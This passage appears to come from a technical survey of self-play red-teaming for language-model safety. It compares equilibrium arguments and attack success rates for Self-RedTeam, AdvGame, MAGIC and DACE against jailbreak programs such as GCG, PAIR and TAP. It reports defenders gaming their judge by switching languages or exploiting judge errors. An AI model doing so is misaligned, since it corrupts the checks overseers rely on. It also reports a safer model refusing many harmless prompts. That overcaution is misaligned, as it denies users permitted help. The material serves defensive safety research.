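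The KL penalty is a bigger problem, and the appendix's argument leaves it out. Self-RedTeam penalises both roles for moving away from the original model, with a weight of 0.01. In the ideal penalised game, a prompt that gives the attacker a reward 1 higher than the alternatives becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the original model. But a particular prompt of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), each with a probability of 5 per cent, had a probability of only about e⁻¹⁵⁰ under that model, so the attacker would still send it only about once in 10²² games. A harmful answer to it would barely lower the defender's average reward. Exploitability in the penalised game could therefore be practically zero even though that prompt always works.

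Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the safety game shouldn't be zero-sum. An attacker that only has to lower the defender's score can win by making it produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. They expect a zero-sum version to approximate its equilibrium poorly in practice. Their comparison with Self-RedTeam doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the zero-sum objective, because AdvGame also uses separate networks for the two players and a judge that compares pairs of answers.

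### Subgame-perfect equilibrium

The defender answers after seeing the prompt, so the game is sequential. For such games, subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter concept than Nash equilibrium. It requires every player to respond optimally in every situation that could arise, even those that never do. In the two-prompt game, it rules out the harmful answer to B, because the defender would do better to refuse if the attacker sent B.

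*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) bases its safety theorem on this concept. It defines an answer as safe if its score is at least 0, and assumes that every prompt has a safe answer, such as a refusal. The best available answer to each prompt therefore scores at least 0. An optimal defender only ever gives top-scoring answers, so all its answers are safe. The argument doesn't use the attacker's payoff, so it also holds when the rewards are not zero-sum.

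Wen and colleagues add that their theorem covers every individual answer, while Theorem 1 covers only the average answer to each prompt. They are right about the idealised score. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, a defender could give a harmful answer half of the time and an excellent one otherwise, for an average of 0. With Self-RedTeam's actual game rewards, the difference disappears, because every prompt has an answer that earns the maximum (a refusal if the prompt is harmful, a harmless reply if it is not). The value of the game is therefore that maximum, and the defender can guarantee it only by giving top-scoring answers every time.

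Most of the stronger theorem's conclusion is already in the definition of the equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the defender gives an optimal answer to every prompt, and an optimal answer is safe whenever a safe one exists. The attacker does not affect which defender is ideal. In practice, nobody can train on every prompt, so the attacker is supposed to find the ones that need work. But each update in MAGIC improves only the defender's answers to prompts that the current attacker sends, and nothing in the training directly enforces optimal answers to other prompts.

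The KL penalty partly substitutes for subgame perfection. Paulus and colleagues show that AdvGame's penalised game has a unique Nash equilibrium, in which the defender's strategy does not depend on the attacker. The penalty makes the attacker give some probability to every prompt the reference model might write, so the defender's answer to each matters at least slightly. However, harmful answers never disappear completely. With AdvGame's penalty weight of 0.1, if a harmful answer scores 1 less than a safe one, its odds relative to the safe answer are about 22,000 times lower than under the reference model.

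### Prompts and judges outside the theorem

Both theorems cover every possible prompt, but the trained attackers rewrite seed prompts into readable text, and training mostly uses exchanges of one message and one answer. Defences transfer only partly to other kinds of attack. AdvGame deliberately leaves out GCG, a method that appends strings chosen using the target's gradients and often produces unreadable text. When Paulus and colleagues tested their defended version of Qwen2.5-7B, GCG succeeded on 25.3 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 10.0 per cent for TAP and 7.2 per cent for PAIR, two programs that repeatedly reword a request in readable language.

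The theorems also define safety by the judge's score, so a defender at equilibrium may give harmful answers that the judge misses. Players can learn to exploit such errors during training. When Paulus and colleagues replaced their pairwise judge with one that scores each answer separately, the training curves looked better, but the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts, rose from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the defender's reward whenever more than 30 per cent of the letters in its answer to an English request were non-Latin, because switching languages was an easy way to evade the judge.

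Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam's defender also improved on benchmarks with predefined labels and in tests with other judges. This is some evidence that its safety improved and that the gains were not just the result of errors by Self-RedTeam's judge. The theorem would still require a judge that is right about every answer.

### Attack success in the experiments

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, using 26,000 seed prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 74.2 to 37.2 per cent, while training against a fixed set of attacks reduced it to 50.5 per cent. The advantage of self-play over fixed attacks was uneven. On the adversarial prompts in HarmBench, another standard test, attacks succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender 16.1 per cent of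 the time with self-play and 15.9 per cent with fixed attacks. Self-play helped more on WildJailbreak, which is also the source of the seed prompts.

MAGIC uses separate models for the two roles. Its attacker first learns from examples of 20 rewriting strategies, and the players then take turns training, switching every 15 steps. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, some of whom also worked on MAGIC, extend the method in two ways. They reward the attacker for covering a grid of 120 combinations of topic and style, and they keep a store of successful old attacks for the defender to practise against. The following figures are attack success rates against Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

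| Defender | WildJailbreak | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 44.4 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.9 |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 31.9 | 40.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 |
| MAGIC | 19.8 | 25.3 | 35.6 | 54.7 | 85.4 |
| DACE | 6.8 | 17.8 | 33.4 | 42.8 | 79.1 |

WildJailbreak consists of fixed prompts, while the other columns show results against programs that search for a working attack. X-Teaming spreads an attack over several messages and counts as successful if any of ten strategies works. All three training methods make the model safer, but the gains are much larger on the fixed prompts than against most of the programs. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference, because MAGIC and DACE were trained with the judge that scored the WildJailbreak column, while GPT-4o judged PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo.

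Making a model safer can also make it less helpful. AdvGame's version of Llama 3.1 complied with only 69.9 per cent of harmless prompts that were worded to look harmful, compared with 98.8 per cent for the original model.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues measure exploitability, but their fixed-prompt tests imply a lower bound on it. The defender answers without random sampling, so a prompt that works once should work every time. By the judge's labels, every defender in the table therefore has an exploitability of at least ½ in the idealised game. The success rates distinguish between defenders much better than this bound does, but they depend heavily on the test set-up. Against Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender, PAIR succeeds 18.5 per cent of the time in the tests by Liu and colleagues, 31.9 per cent in those by Wen and colleagues and 37.2 per cent in those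 by Paulus and colleagues. As with learned adversaries in Go, a weak result for one attack shows little about how well the best possible attack would do.

### Signs that training stops short of equilibrium

Liu and colleagues point out that Self-RedTeam's defender eventually gives harmless answers to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. Wen and colleagues test attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training against one another, and conclude that the game stabilises and reaches an equilibrium. Both observations cover only opponents that training produced. Play could stabilise because no better attack exists, or because the attacker has stopped finding better ones. Gradient play can also settle at points that are not equilibria.

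Yu and colleagues provide a more direct test. They gave several attackers the same 600 harmful requests and measured how often each attacker succeeded, in per cent:

| Attacker | Against MAGIC's defender | Against DACE's defender | Average against four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.5 | 10.3 | 33.5 |
| MAGIC, 150 steps | 7.7 | 4.0 | 43.9 |
| MAGIC, 300 steps | 3.8 | 3.7 | 14.3 |
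| DACE, 300 steps | 16.3 | 5.3 | 67.7 |

Ordinary attacker–defender training doesn't appear to reach an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense. At an equilibrium, MAGIC's attacker would be a best response to MAGIC's defender, but the untrained model does better against that defender, and DACE's attacker does better still. Yu and colleagues describe the outcome of such training as a "shallow equilibrium", in which the attacker repeats a few tricks and the defender forgets how to handle others.

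DACE's players seem to fail the same test. Their attacker succeeds against their defender 5.3 per cent of the time, about half as often as the untrained model does. Yu and colleagues attribute the low figure to a strong defender, and the attacker's success against other models supports this. But an attacker at equilibrium could not gain by returning to its untrained strategy. The result is strong evidence against equilibrium but not proof, because the test uses a different judge from the training game and leaves out harmless seeds.

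Attackers also tend to narrow their range of attacks in other experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that both players' rewards fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps, but by then the attacker relied on a few ways of framing its requests. The defender remained weak against unfamiliar jailbreaks. When both players started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the narrowing with other models. In three runs, the average distance between attacks on the same topic fell to 61–63 per cent of its initial level while attack success rose.

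The defender's learning is probably not the main cause of the attacker's loss of diversity. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava froze the defender. Diversity fell to 50 per cent of its initial level after 12 updates to the attacker, compared with 89 per cent when the defender also learned. Each figure comes from a single run. Tava attributes the loss to a reward that depends only on success. This fits the theory, because a single prompt can be a best response to a fixed defender, so the attacker gains nothing by varying its approach. Liu and colleagues found that 86.3 per cent of attacks used one tactic when the defender was fixed, while no tactic exceeded 30 per cent in self-play.

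Shrinking gains are another unreliable sign of convergence. *CHASE* (2026) reports three cycles of attacker and defender training in which the gain per cycle fell from 23 to 10 percentage points, and interprets this as a converging game. But the attacks also became less convincing, with their average rating falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5, so the attacker may have been running out of good attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) credits its zero-sum reward with stabilising self-play. A zero-sum reward prevents both players from improving their payoffs at once, but gradient play still cycles in matching pennies, which is also zero-sum.

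When one network plays both roles, each update can change both at once, and training can stop because the two roles' gradients cancel, even if each role could still improve separately. AdvGame and MAGIC avoid this by using two networks. AdvGame also generates its training games with moving averages of the players' weights. Removing this averaging raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent, while replacing the trained attacker with a fixed one raised it only to 16.6 per cent.

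The earlier *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) made closeness to equilibrium an explicit goal. It kept populations of attackers and defenders and repeatedly solved the restricted game between them, much as PSRO does, to reduce exploitability. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC dropped the populations and train only the current players. DACE stores old attacks, which restores some of the memory that populations provided. In cross-play, its final defender still resisted attackers from early in training.
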